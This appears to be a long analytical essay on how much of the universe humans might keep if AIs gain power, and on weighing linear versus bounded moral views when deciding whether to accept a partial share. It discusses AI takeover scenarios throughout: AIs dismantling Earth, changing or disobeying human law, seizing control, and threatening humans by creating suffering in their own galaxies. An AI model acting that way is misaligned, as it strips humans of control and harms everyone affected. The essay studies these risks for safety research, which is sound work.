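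Yudkowsky's conclusion applies only to AIs that don't care about humans, and he leaves whether they might care to another argument. His essay appeared on LessWrong as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (an ASI is an artificial superintelligence), and many of the replies there are about that question. One commenter cites the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that AIs might care slightly about what happens to people. Another points out that humans would be asking to keep something they already have. This commenter compares them to the founder of a company that made $77 a year, who asks for a $77 pension after Arnault takes it over and makes billions, rather than to strangers asking Arnault for money.

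Other commenters doubt that slight goodwill would be enough. An AI might be willing to pay a dollar to save a person's life, but once AIs were taking the Earth apart, keeping someone supplied with air and food would cost much more. Slight goodwill might also take a form that nobody wants, such as locking people in a palace of pleasures. One commenter suggests that if an AI could have a faint wish to protect people, it could also have a faint wish to watch its enemies suffer.

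Whether goodwill is enough depends on how much the AIs would have to give up to spare humanity. Suppose they would give up at most a trillionth of everything they could ever use, or about ten billion star systems. If they needed ten hours of the Sun's full output to launch their spacecraft, leaving the Earth its sunlight would delay them by less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Using Ord's estimate of how quickly galaxies move out of reach, they would lose about one star system, far less than they would be willing to give up.

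But AIs would probably start out on Earth, and sparing it might mean building their first factories more slowly. At the same rate, a year's delay would lose them about two trillion star systems, 200 times as much as they were willing to give up, so the longest delay they would accept is less than two days. Slight goodwill could therefore be enough to protect humans once the AIs had spread into space, but not in the earlier years, when humans would be most in their way.

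### What would hold a share in place

Suppose that humans keep a fifth of all resources by owning a fifth of the shares in AI companies, protected by ordinary law. Their share of resources would shrink if companies they don't own grew faster, and they could lose the rest if the AIs changed the law or stopped obeying it. Wealth alone might not protect them, as the decline of the aristocracy suggests.

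Under the second settlement, humans hold a fifth of the star systems and control those systems' defences. Once every star system has an owner, faster growth elsewhere can no longer reduce humans' share. If attacking a system would use more resources than the attacker would gain, the AIs also have no reason to try, whatever they think of humans.

Votes are even easier to dilute than shares in companies. Suppose that eight billion people and eight billion AIs each have one vote, and the number of AIs doubles every year. After ten years, humans have less than 0.1% of the votes, although no human has lost a vote. Guaranteeing humans a fixed fraction of the votes would prevent this, but only if humans could enforce that rule against a far more capable majority.

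A human share is therefore most likely to last if humans get something like the second settlement while they still have the power to bargain for it. They are more likely to lose everything if they accept the first settlement and expect to improve it later. The first settlement may seem good enough because people could be getting richer every year, but by the time they wanted better terms, the AIs might no longer need anything from them.

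## What the part that humans do not control would be worth

Humans who keep their share forever still leave the rest of the universe to someone else, and how much they lose depends on what happens there. The earlier formula $V = s\,h + (1-s)\,a$ combines the human share $s$ with how well humans and AIs use resources, $h$ and $a$. Compared with full human control, the fraction of value lost is

$$\frac{h - V}{h} = (1-s)\left(1 - \frac{a}{h}\right)$$

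| How well AIs use resources | Loss if humans keep 10% | Loss if humans keep 50% | Loss if humans keep 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do as much harm as humans would do good | 180% | 100% | 20% |
| They produce nothing of value | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Half as well as humans | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| As well as humans | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Twice as well as humans | a gain of 90% | a gain of 50% | a gain of 10% |

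This is only an illustration. It takes a linear view and assumes that who makes the decisions doesn't matter in itself. But it shows how much depends on $a$. If humans keep a tenth of the galaxies and AIs produce half as much value with the rest as humans would, the loss is the same as if humans keep 55% and AIs produce nothing of value with the rest.

### AIs as descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people who worry about AI are too quick to treat AIs as outsiders rather than as humanity's descendants, and that they seek too much control over the values that steer the future. They fear that AIs will have values too different from ours, but he argues that by default the humans of the distant future will too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this critique in *An even deeper atheism* (2024).

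The comparison implies only that $a$ may not be much lower than $h$, not that AIs would use galaxies well. Suppose that, by our standards, the distant human future would be worth 0.02 and an AI future 0.01. Humans who keep a tenth of the galaxies then lose 45% of the value they would otherwise have had, but that value was small to begin with. Human descendants will also start out with human brains and a human upbringing, so their values may never drift as far from ours as an AI's values are at the start. Carlsmith finds parts of Hanson's critique implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort.

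*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often give low estimates of $a$ because they picture a stereotypical paperclip maximiser, or assume that without extraordinary efforts AIs will have more or less random preferences. Its evidence is partly a Twitter poll, which is weak, and even a good poll could show only why people hold the belief, not that it is false. Still, companies train AIs on human writing and for human purposes, so it is strange to assume by default that their preferences will be random.

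Doubts about AI consciousness don't justify an estimate near zero either. If AIs have a 70% chance of being conscious and humans certainly are, this doubt alone lowers $a$ by 30%. AIs might also have richer experiences than people.

The essay quotes Paul Christiano, who thinks that many people are too willing to be happy for AI descendants whatever they choose to do. They think of AIs as children who will spread through the universe and make their own strange kind of art. Christiano finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising its own strange kind of profit. It isn't obvious that this would have any value, though it might.

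Whether an AI deserves kind treatment is a separate question from whether it would be good if the AI got what it wants. A conscious AI could suffer if people mistreated it and still want to fill the galaxies with something worthless. Its goals matter far more to the long-term future than its own experiences, because the things it builds may vastly exceed it in scale. Christiano worries that people will confuse the two questions, especially once companies can design AIs to win sympathy.

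He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI, one that tries to do what people want. If extinction has a value of 0, a good successor must use resources at least 90% as well as an aligned AI would.

Christiano argues that some unaligned AIs would meet this standard. He imagines researchers who simulate evolution on an Earth-like planet until an intelligent civilisation appears, then hand it control of the real world. They haven't aligned this civilisation with anyone, but if it arose much as ours did, it's hard to see why its future should be much worse. Before handing over control, the researchers could even test whether it would be equally generous to others. Christiano knows that nobody could build AI this way in practice. His example shows that a future can be good even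 if those who control it aren't aligned with humans, but it is little evidence about the AIs that companies build.

Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs' own flourishing would recover 25% of the expected value lost by building them, though he thought that more reflection could lower this to 0% or raise it above 90%. If humans kept a tenth of the galaxies, the loss would be 68% with 25% recovery, 90% with no recovery and 9% with 90% recovery. His uncertainty about $a$ therefore covers nearly the whole range from a slight loss to a near-total one.

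Some of this disagreement would remain even if everyone knew exactly what the AIs would do. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts two views about what makes a future great. On the "humanity forever" view, a great future has recognisably human values, and a future in which AIs make the decisions might seem empty even if the AIs reflect carefully and do nothing offensive. On the other view, which includes Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor", a great future must be radically different from humanity today. For the same galaxies, someone who holds the first view could put $a$ near 0, while someone who holds the second could put it above $h$.

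### Value that nobody aims at

$a$ could be low even if AIs don't pursue something as worthless as paperclips. If only a narrow range of futures is very good, AIs that don't care about what is good would reach that range only by accident. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) calls this an extraordinary coincidence unless something explains it. MacAskill notes that a society run by AIs could reach a near-best future, but in his example the AIs find the right moral view and want to act on it.

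AIs could still produce some value by accident. AIs with almost any goal would probably acquire knowledge, achieve feats of engineering and create complex systems. If any of these is good in itself, $a$ is above 0 even if the AIs want them only as a means to other ends. But agents usually produce less of something when they want it only as a means than when they want it for its own sake. Forethought compares Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, with Bob, who finds it useful to be well-read. Alice will end up with far more books, including many that she never reads. Bob's library would still have some value, and an AI civilisation that valued science only for its uses might learn a great deal.

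The same indifference could make $a$ negative. Evolution seems to have favoured pain because it guides animals' behaviour effectively. An AI that didn't care about suffering might build workers that feel pain if pain made them better at their jobs. If humans use a tenth of the galaxies as well as possible, the future as a whole becomes worse than extinction once $a$ falls below about −0.11. It would reach that level if a ninth of the AIs' galaxies were as bad as the best ones are good, and the rest were empty.

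AIs might also take galaxies that aliens would otherwise have used well. The scale sets human extinction at 0, so the baseline includes whatever aliens would do afterward. If aliens would have reached half of the galaxies and used them as well as possible, AIs that arrived first and did nothing worthwhile would make the universe worse than if life on Earth had died out. Nobody knows whether such aliens exist, and they could just as well have been cruel.

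### A human takeover and an AI takeover

Even if humans keep every galaxy, the value of $h$ depends on which humans decide how to use them. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson 2025) compares an AI that seizes the world with a person or small group that uses AI to do the same. Under a human dictator, the human share would still be 100%, but most people would hesitate to say that humanity had kept control.

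Davidson thinks the human could plausibly be worse than the AI. People fall far short of their own moral standards, and he found the AI models of early 2025 nicer, more patient, more honest and less selfish than people, so he expects future AIs to live up to human standards better than a randomly chosen human would. He calls the work a rough research note. In Forethought's newsletter, he adds that companies will train later AIs much more for economically useful work and proportionally less to be helpful, harmless and honest, which could make them less nice.

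But neither a randomly chosen human nor an average AI is likely to seize the world. The forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* includes the objection that a takeover is evidence of unusually bad values, and that we are much less sure about AIs' values than about humans'. Suppose a future controlled by a human would be worth either 0.4 or 0.6, and one controlled by an AI either 0.2 or 1, with each value equally likely. The AI's future is better on average, at 0.6 compared with 0.5. But if only the worse kind of each tries to take over, a human takeover is worth 0.4 and an AI takeover 0.2.

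One reader of the forum version says that several people had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation than an AI takeover. Davidson's title says only that a human takeover might be worse, which seems right. An AI's good behavior in conversation is also limited evidence of what it would do with the galaxies, since it has no chance to take control of them in a conversation.

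### Fragility between humans

If slightly wrong values would remove almost all of the future's value, as Yudkowsky claims, most people should worry about each other's values as well as those of AIs. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be content with endless repetitions of the best experience, or with wonderful experiences that have no connection to reality. If they still felt that way after careful thought, their ideal futures would be nearly worthless by Yudkowsky's standard.

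People with different moral views agree fairly well about familiar cases, partly because people developed those views to fit the same intuitions. Almost everyone thinks that giving to the poor is good and stealing from them is bad. The writer Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, imagines people taking these views to extremes. A utilitarian might fill the universe with drugged rats, while a religious believer might want everyone to sing hymns inside enormous jewelled cubes.

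Even people who share a moral theory could want very different futures. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about most charities, but one group's ideal is a universe full of bliss and the other's might be an empty one. Two classical utilitarians could also disagree about which experience is the most blissful, and each might think that a future devoted to the other's choice would lose nearly all the value it could have had.

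The reasons for expecting AIs' values to go astray also apply to people. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the first AIs to be a mess of conflicting parts, whose behaviour will depend on how they resolve those conflicts. Human minds are like this too. Yudkowsky says that reality corrects an agent's false beliefs but not its wrong values, and this is also true of a person who thinks about ethics for a million years.

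Carlsmith extends this reasoning until you can trust nobody else with the future, and then not even your future self, because a book, a love affair or indigestion might change your values slightly. He doesn't accept this conclusion, and expects very many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser. But anyone who rejects it has to give up or qualify one of the premises, which may also weaken the case against AIs. If people's values can differ somewhat without ruining the future, we need to know how much difference is too much, and whether AIs exceed it.

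### Why people might be safer than they look

One reply is that people would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that its supporters haven't defended. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start together are still close after ten metres, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction leaves them far apart. People today have hardly begun this reflection. With advanced technology, they could also redesign their minds and consult AI advisers with different personalities, which would give them many more ways to diverge.

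People may also ignore conclusions that they would reach on reflection. Forethought gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner who suspects that, after years of study, they would conclude that a stranger's interests matter just as much. Few people would cancel the present for that reason. Great wealth may not make people much more generous either. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their combined wealth would earn at a 5% return.

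A better reply is that people care to some extent whether others get what they want. Suppose Alice gives Bob's satisfaction half as much weight as her own projects. Every galaxy Bob uses to his satisfaction is then worth half as much to her as one of her own, however odd she finds his plans. Even complete egoists who all want good food and don't care whether others starve can agree to support an AI that feeds everyone. Both arguments hold only if people's concern for each other, or their agreement, lasts once one person has the power to ignore it.

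Forethought describes three possibilities that lay out the disagreement about humans and AIs. They differ in which minds would come to share the same moral view and act on it under good conditions.

| Who would agree | Value of a human future | Value of an AI future | Effect of AIs taking 90% of the galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | Very low | Very low | Little changes, because there was little to lose |
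| Humans, but not AIs | High | Very low | About 90% of the value disappears |
| Many humans and many AIs | High | High | Most of the value remains |

Human control makes a great difference only if humans are much more likely than AIs to reach the best futures, which Forethought considers less plausible than many people think. If the best futures are a very narrow target, shared human nature probably isn't precise enough to lead everyone there. Something in the world, such as the strength of the moral arguments or the nature of good experiences, would have to guide people, and it might guide AIs too. This argument is much weaker if the target is only fairly narrow, because human nature could then be enough to get most people within range while AIs with a different starting point missed it.

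### Population growth and a shrinking share

A reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that the argument for fearing AIs with other values would also apply to babies. If humans have different values, population growth adds people who don't share yours and reduces your share of power. Yet the reader doubts that, even from a selfish point of view, they would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of eight billion. For the same reason, they doubt that the eight billion humans alive now would be made worse off by adding 72 billion AIs of human ability, or eight billion AIs each nine times as powerful as a human.

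In both cases humans are left with a tenth of all power, the same share as in the first column of the opening table. The reader is probably right that losing share in this way could be good for people today. More people means more inventors, more specialists and more trade, so each person can have a smaller fraction of a much larger economy and still be richer. The reader adds that things could go very badly if the AIs were warlike, weren't part of human culture or formed a natural coalition against humans.

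The argument is harder to extend to the cosmic endowment, because newcomers can't make more galaxies. If $10^{22}$ star systems are divided equally among eight billion people, each person gets about 1.25 trillion. If they are divided among 80 billion agents, each gets 125 billion. Someone who wants a comfortable life loses nothing, but someone who values resources linearly loses 90% of what they could have done themselves. Whether that matters depends on how the newcomers use their share, so the effect of population growth still depends on $a$.

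Ordinary neighbours also have more in common than the objection assumes. Nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the air, and most people follow basic rules even when they could get away with breaking them. Adding people who lacked these restraints would be bad for everyone else. So population growth is a reassuring comparison for AIs that would behave like ordinary neighbours, but much less reassuring for the AIs that worry Yudkowsky.

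### When humans would waste most of the future anyway

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. The reasons for optimism in *Convergence and Compromise* first moved him closer to 10%, and he later settled on 5–10%. At the low end of this range, $h$ is 0.05, so if AIs take everything and produce nothing of value, the loss is only 0.05. If humans keep a tenth of the galaxies, the loss is 0.045. These losses are smaller if the AIs produce anything worthwhile and larger if they cause suffering.

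Doubling how well humans use resources, from 0.05 to 0.10, would therefore add as much value as preventing a takeover that was otherwise certain. MacAskill gives a similar example in which humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the future is worth 10% of the best possible one if it does. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.02, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.72, or 36 times as much. He concedes that improving surviving futures this much may be much harder.

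Even on these figures, a takeover would destroy everything that humans could have expected to achieve. But someone who believes that humans would waste 95% of the future's potential can't also describe human control as worth nearly all of it.

Christiano prefers aligned AI mainly because it keeps options open. Humans who stayed in control could think for longer and hand the universe to AIs later if that seemed best, whereas AIs that had taken over might never hand it back. This is a good reason to want control, but an estimate of $h$ should already include the chance that humans will change their minds and do better, so this benefit shouldn't be added to $h$ separately.

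### Are many controllers better than one?

Perhaps the danger comes less from any particular set of values than from giving one agent unlimited power. Carlsmith notes that people have never all shared the same goals. They live together partly because laws, rivals and institutions prevent anyone from remaking the world, so nobody has to find out what another person would do with unlimited power.

Carlsmith doubts that several AIs would automatically be safer than one. If one wants staples and another wants thumbtacks, they may fight or trade, but the galaxies still fill up with staples, thumbtacks or both. He allows that a mix may be better than only one kind, but asks how much better. The AIs might divide the universe between them or agree on a single plan that serves all their goals. In both cases, people whose values none of the AIs share get nothing. Competition could produce a livelier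 future than one ruler would, but its supporters need to explain why that future would also be good by human standards.

Having more controllers makes it more likely that at least one has good values. Suppose that each controller has an independent 1% chance of using resources superbly and otherwise wastes them. The chance that at least one uses them superbly is 1% with one controller and 63% with 100 equal controllers. This doesn't change expected value on a linear view, because on average 1% of the resources are used well in both cases. On a bounded view it can increase expected value enormously, because a single good controller with a hundredth of the galaxies may be enough to achieve nearly all the value. So dividing power raises expected value on a linear view only if the controllers can do better together than they would separately.

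### Trading with people who want something else

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues that agents with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one takes everything. Forethought explains how compromise could give each side much more than its share of resources would suggest. For example, a millionaire who loves Roman coins owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth but can acquire most of the coins with Julius Caesar's portrait, because most of their owners would rather have the money.

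Moral trade works the same way, except that at least one side trades to make the world better by its own standards. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering. On a larger scale, people who want a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, take every other galaxy. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, even if one started with much less power.

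Humans who are easy to satisfy could also trade some of their galaxies for better treatment of minds in the AIs' galaxies. Suppose humans own a tenth of the 20 billion galaxies but want only one for themselves, and preventing suffering in the AIs' galaxies would reduce what the AIs produce by 1%. Humans could make up for that loss by giving the AIs about 180 million galaxies, and would still have over 1.8 billion.

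Trade is harder if both sides have linear views, because each always wants more resources. They can gain if they find a "hybrid good", Forethought's term for something that serves both sets of values at once. For example, hedonists and people who value wisdom might together create beings who are both blissful and wise. Let $q$ be the fraction of its ideal value that each side gets from a galaxy devoted to the hybrid. If humans start with a share $s$, and the AIs accept any deal that leaves them no worse off, the most that humans can get is

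$$\frac{s\,q}{1-q}$$

as long as $q$ is above one half and the result is no more than $q$. Suppose that humans start with a tenth and $q$ is 0.8. The two sides can devote half of all galaxies to the hybrid and leave the rest to the AIs. The AIs still get 90% of their ideal, while humans get 40% of theirs instead of 10%. If $q$ is 0.5 or less, neither side gains.

Forethought expects $q$ to be low for most pairs of linear views, because the best use of resources on each view is probably very specific. People with similar values can be the worst trading partners. If two people both value worship but believe in different gods, the same resources can't satisfy both. Either of them might make a good deal with someone who mainly cares about the environment. So AIs with quite alien goals could be better partners for humans than AIs with almost human goals, if humans and the alien AIs want different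 things from the same resources.

If the correct moral view is linear, much depends on how many resources its supporters have before any trade. Forethought guesses that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic when the bargaining happens, altruists will make up roughly one in 100 of the people with linear preferences. Reflection and great wealth could give many others linear preferences too, including selfish preferences such as wanting to collect galaxies.

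The parties must also be free to trade and able to rely on each other's promises. Superintelligent advisers might find deals that humans would miss and make contracts that nobody can break. But a majority could ban what a minority values most. Forethought compares this to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might see as banning some of the best goods available. If only a few people hold power, the best moral views may go unrepresented. Humans also need something to offer, or AIs may trade only with each other, as Yudkowsky expects.

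### The danger of threats

Bargaining also gives each side a reason to threaten the other. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Bob may give in, or he may refuse and she may carry out the threat. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

Humans might be particularly vulnerable to harm from a distance, because most people care about suffering wherever it happens and AIs might not. An AI could hurt people without attacking their star systems by creating suffering in its own galaxies. The distances and defences that might protect a human share would not prevent this.

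Even a few executed threats could destroy most of the future's value if suffering counts for more than happiness. Suppose that humans use a tenth of the galaxies as well as possible, and that AIs use 1% of the remaining galaxies to carry out threats and leave the others neutral in value. If each threat galaxy is ten times as bad as a human galaxy is good, the future's value falls from 0.10 to 0.01, where 1 is the value of using every galaxy as well as possible. If each is 20 times as bad, the future's value is −0.08.

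Forethought thinks that if a small but meaningful fraction of resources goes to executed threats, a mostly great future is likely only on bounded views that combine good and bad before applying the ceiling and don't give bad things much extra weight. If nobody carries out such threats, trade could lead to a mostly great future on nearly all the views it considers except linear ones. But it isn't obvious that all sides would agree to a legal system that prevented threats, or that such a system would last. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that unprevented threats could leave the future worse than nothing. Researchers have published little on how to prevent them, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely.

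## How to weigh the views when unsure which is right

Suppose AIs offer humans a secure 1% of the galaxies forever. Accepting loses 99% of the future's value on a linear view but almost none on a view with a low ceiling. Many people find both views partly convincing, and they may have to decide whether to accept before philosophers agree on which view is right.

An obvious approach is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. You give each view a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. For each option, you multiply its value on each view by your credence in that view and add up the results, then choose the option with the highest total. With a credence of one half in each view, the offer is worth $0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.505$. If the alternative is to try to keep everything and die out if the attempt fails, taking the offer is better on this approach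 unless the attempt has more than a 50.5% chance of success.

This calculation assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on both views, which neither view implies. Each view's numbers from 0 to 1 represent only how it ranks gambles, and multiplying them all by a million wouldn't change the ranking. You could instead assume that the views agree about the value of one well-used star system, say 0.5. The best future is then worth $5 \times 10^{21}$ on the linear view and 1 on the bounded view. The linear view now almost entirely determines the average, even though you are no more confident in it than before, and you should turn the offer down if the attempt has more than about a 1% chance of success.

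### Two options on three scales

Moorhouse and MacAskill use three utilitarian views, each with a credence of one third, to illustrate the problem. The figure for common-sense utopia on the linear view is far higher than it would realistically be, but it is small enough for the example.

| | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling but no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
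| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of the utopia is

$$\frac{0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8}{3} \approx 0.533$$

so a guaranteed utopia is as good as a 53.3% chance of the best future and extinction otherwise. (The essay prints 54%.)

They then compare two options. The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of the utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If the dystopia is the worst feasible future, the options have these values:

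| | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling but no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Upside-focused | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999.3 |

A plain average gives 0.53 for safety and −333 for upside, which makes the upside-focused option far worse than extinction. Nearly all of the −333 comes from the view without a floor.

Another method is to equalise variance, which measures how widely values spread around their average. You assign each outcome an overall probability, calculate the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) on each view, and divide that view's values by it. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the two options almost equally good on this method, with safety slightly ahead. One set of probabilities that gives this result is 20% for the best future, 40% for the utopia, 39% for extinction and 1% for the worst future. The standard deviations are then about 0.42,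 0.45 and 995, and dividing by 995 greatly reduces the influence of the view without a floor.

One can also compare the views in pairs. The linear view and the view without a floor both treat suffering as bad without limit, so it is natural to assume they agree about how bad the worst future is. The two bounded views have the same ceiling, so it is natural to assume they agree about how good the best future is. Together, these assumptions leave the linear view's numbers unchanged and divide all the numbers on both bounded views by 10,000.

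| How the views are compared | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Same difference between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Same variance | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| In pairs | 0.017 | 0.167 |

Numbers are comparable only within a row, because each row has its own units. Under the pairwise method, the upside-focused option is about ten times as good as the safety-focused one, even though its 10% chance of dystopia hasn't changed.

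Equalising variance also has the odd effect that believing dystopias are more common can make a fixed risk of dystopia seem more acceptable. If the general probability of the worst future rises from 1% to 5%, and that of extinction falls to 35%, values on the view without a floor spread more widely. The method then gives that view even less influence, and the upside-focused option wins by 0.64 to 0.52.

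### Should the linear view count for more?

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the plain average because it makes a view's influence depend on the size of the universe. When astronomers discovered other galaxies, someone using this method would have had to cut the linear view's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been in choices whose effects they already knew. The discovery doesn't seem like a good reason to give the linear view less weight.

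Under the two methods that Forethought finds more plausible, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is larger on the linear view than on either bounded view. Forethought concludes that linear views should count for more, at least when every option is better than extinction. None of the five scales it considers reverses this conclusion.

How much more the linear view should count is far less clear. In the pairwise comparison, the difference between extinction and the best future is 10,000 times as large on the linear view as on the bounded ones. If the views are scaled to have equal variance under the original probabilities, the difference is about 2.4 on the linear view and 2.2 on the view with a ceiling and a floor. If you thought those two views equally likely and used that scaling, an offer of 1% of the galaxies would be worth about 0.48 of the best future. If the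 variance were calculated with a probability of only 1% for the best future and 58% for extinction, the offer would be worth about 0.26. The offer is close to worthless only on a scale like the pairwise one, so the argument that linear views should count for more doesn't by itself justify turning down a small share.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention a reason to give linear views less influence. If representatives of each view could make a deal before anyone knew how large the universe is, the linear representative would trade all influence in small universes for more influence in enormous ones, where far more is at stake on the linear view. The bounded representative would accept, because a large universe offers little extra value on the bounded view. Under this deal, the bounded view should decide what happens in our reachable universe if it turns out to be small. But nobody made this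 deal, and it isn't obvious why a person should keep to one they would only have made in ignorance.

### Ever higher stakes

If views with higher stakes count for more, the linear view may be outweighed by a more extreme one. Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside views on which value grows faster than resources, because they find them very implausible. But suppose value grows with the square of the resources used, and all views assign the same value to one star system. The best future is then worth $10^{44}$ systems instead of $10^{22}$. A credence of one in $10^{20}$ in this view would outweigh near-certainty in the linear one, and the 1% offer would fall from one hundredth of the best future's value to about one five-thousandth. A view on which value grows with the cube of resources could dominate in the same way.

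Extreme views about suffering can have the same effect. Even if you reduce your credence in the view without a floor from one third to one in a thousand and divide the rest equally between the other two views, the upside-focused option is still worse than extinction on the plain average.

Defenders of averaging reply that ordinary expected value has the same problem, since a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a certain small one. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, thinks the two cases differ. Choosing a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives over saving one for certain doesn't seem like a mistake. Now suppose the alternative to saving a life is converting someone to a religion that you think has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and that if it is true, the conversion is as good as saving a billion lives. Choosing the conversion does seem like a mistake.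 You know that saving a billion lives would be valuable, but you are almost sure that the conversion would be worth nothing. This difference is plausible, but we can't work out from it how much influence an unlikely view should have.

### A parliament of views

Bostrom (2009) suggested a "parliamentary model" of moral uncertainty, which he described as a metaphor rather than an exact theory. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) develops it in more detail. Each view gets delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates bargain believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to offer something to a small minority. The option with the most votes actually wins. You don't have to compare the size of a loss on one view with the size of a loss on another.

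Suppose 60 delegates hold a linear view and 40 hold a bounded one, and they can choose among three responses to the AIs.

| Response | Value on the linear view | Value on the bounded view |
|---|---|---|
| Accept 1% of the galaxies, with no risk | 0.01 | 1 |
| Try to keep everything, with a 50% risk of extinction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hold out for 40%, with a 10% risk of extinction | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Expected result if the delegates don't compromise | 0.30 | 0.70 |

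Without a compromise, the linear delegates vote to try for everything and the bounded delegates vote for the safe 1%. Both groups expect to do better with the 40% settlement, so they agree to it. Averaging would also choose that settlement, but only if the linear view's credence and scale together give it between about 0.29 and 2.9 times the bounded view's weight. If the two views are scaled to give one star system the same value, averaging favours trying for everything.

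This parliament accepts a permanent partial share, but takes some risk to get a large one. If only one delegate in 100 held the linear view, it would probably accept close to the safe 1%, perhaps taking a tiny extra risk for a slightly larger share. A 1% credence in the linear view therefore has only a small influence here, though it could determine the choice under averaging.

The parliament can be inconsistent, however. With three groups of equal size, two thirds of the delegates may prefer offer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. If the AIs presented two offers at a time, the order could determine which one humans accepted forever. It helps to consider all the offers together and to include other decisions on which delegates could trade votes, but the problem soon becomes too complicated to solve. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Beckstead that any approach to uncertainty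 must be reckless, too timid or inconsistent in this way. They regard the inconsistency as almost necessary to stop extreme views from dominating.

### Bargaining and dividing resources

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the vote with a formula from economics. With two views, one chooses the option with the highest value of

$$(u_1 - d_1)^{p_1}(u_2 - d_2)^{p_2}$$

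where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the option's values on the two views, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are your credences, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the values if the views fail to agree. Multiplying all of one view's numbers by a million doesn't change which option wins.

The result depends on what would happen if bargaining failed, but the bargaining is imaginary, so there is no fact about that. If failure gives each view its worst result in the table, 0.01 and 0.5, the 40% settlement scores highest under the formula. If failure instead leads to the lottery in the last row, and the agreement can itself be a lottery, the highest-scoring option is an 86% chance of holding out for 40% and a 14% chance of trying to keep everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of averaging is better overall than bargaining.

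Plant is more favourable to bargaining, and emphasises that people can often divide their resources. In his example, someone has 60% credence in a total utilitarian view that favours reducing existential risk, and 40% in a person-affecting view that favours helping the global poor. They can spend 60% of their money on the first cause and 40% on the second. Likewise, people could put part of their effort into winning a large human share and part into making sure that AIs treat people well. But once the AIs make a final offer of a treaty, humanity can only accept or reject it, so people would have to find another way to compromise between the views.

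Bargaining also gives too little weight to learning. Suppose you think the linear and bounded views are equally likely, and must choose between the safe 1% and an attempt with a 40% chance of keeping everything. Averaged across the two views, the safe 1% is worth 0.505 and the attempt 0.4. If you could first find out which view was right, you would make the attempt under the linear view and take the safe 1% under the bounded view, for an expected value of 0.7. That would be a good reason to delay a permanent settlement. But imaginary bargainers are already certain of their own views, so they have no reason to study ethics except to gain influence. Plant suggests adding some undecided bargainers, but doesn't work out how they would behave.

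### Views that don't fit the scale

Some person-affecting views can't be averaged with other views, because they leave some futures unranked. Newberry and Ord note that, on one interpretation, even a tiny credence in a view that can't compare the options makes every option incomparable. The bargaining formula has a similar limit. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every view ranks gambles as expected utility theory requires, and they say they don't know how to do without this assumption. A simple parliament works better for such views, because a delegate who can't rank two options can abstain.

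Other person-affecting views do produce numbers, but they bring back the problem of scale. A common-sense utopia that lasts a billion years contains about nine million times the 11 trillion years of life that people alive now could have with the new medicine. The interests of people alive now will hardly affect the average if a good year counts equally on every view, but they will count in full if the difference between extinction and the best future is the same on every view.

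In the parliament, delegates with a person-affecting view would usually join the bounded delegates in favour of the safe 1%, which is far more than eight billion people need. But they might split if the AIs offered the galaxies without the medicine that extends life. People alive now would then have about 40 years left on average if they accepted. If they made the attempt instead, with a 50% risk of extinction and the medicine if it succeeded, the average would be 700 years. Delegates who counted only those years would vote for the attempt, while the bounded delegates would still prefer the offer.
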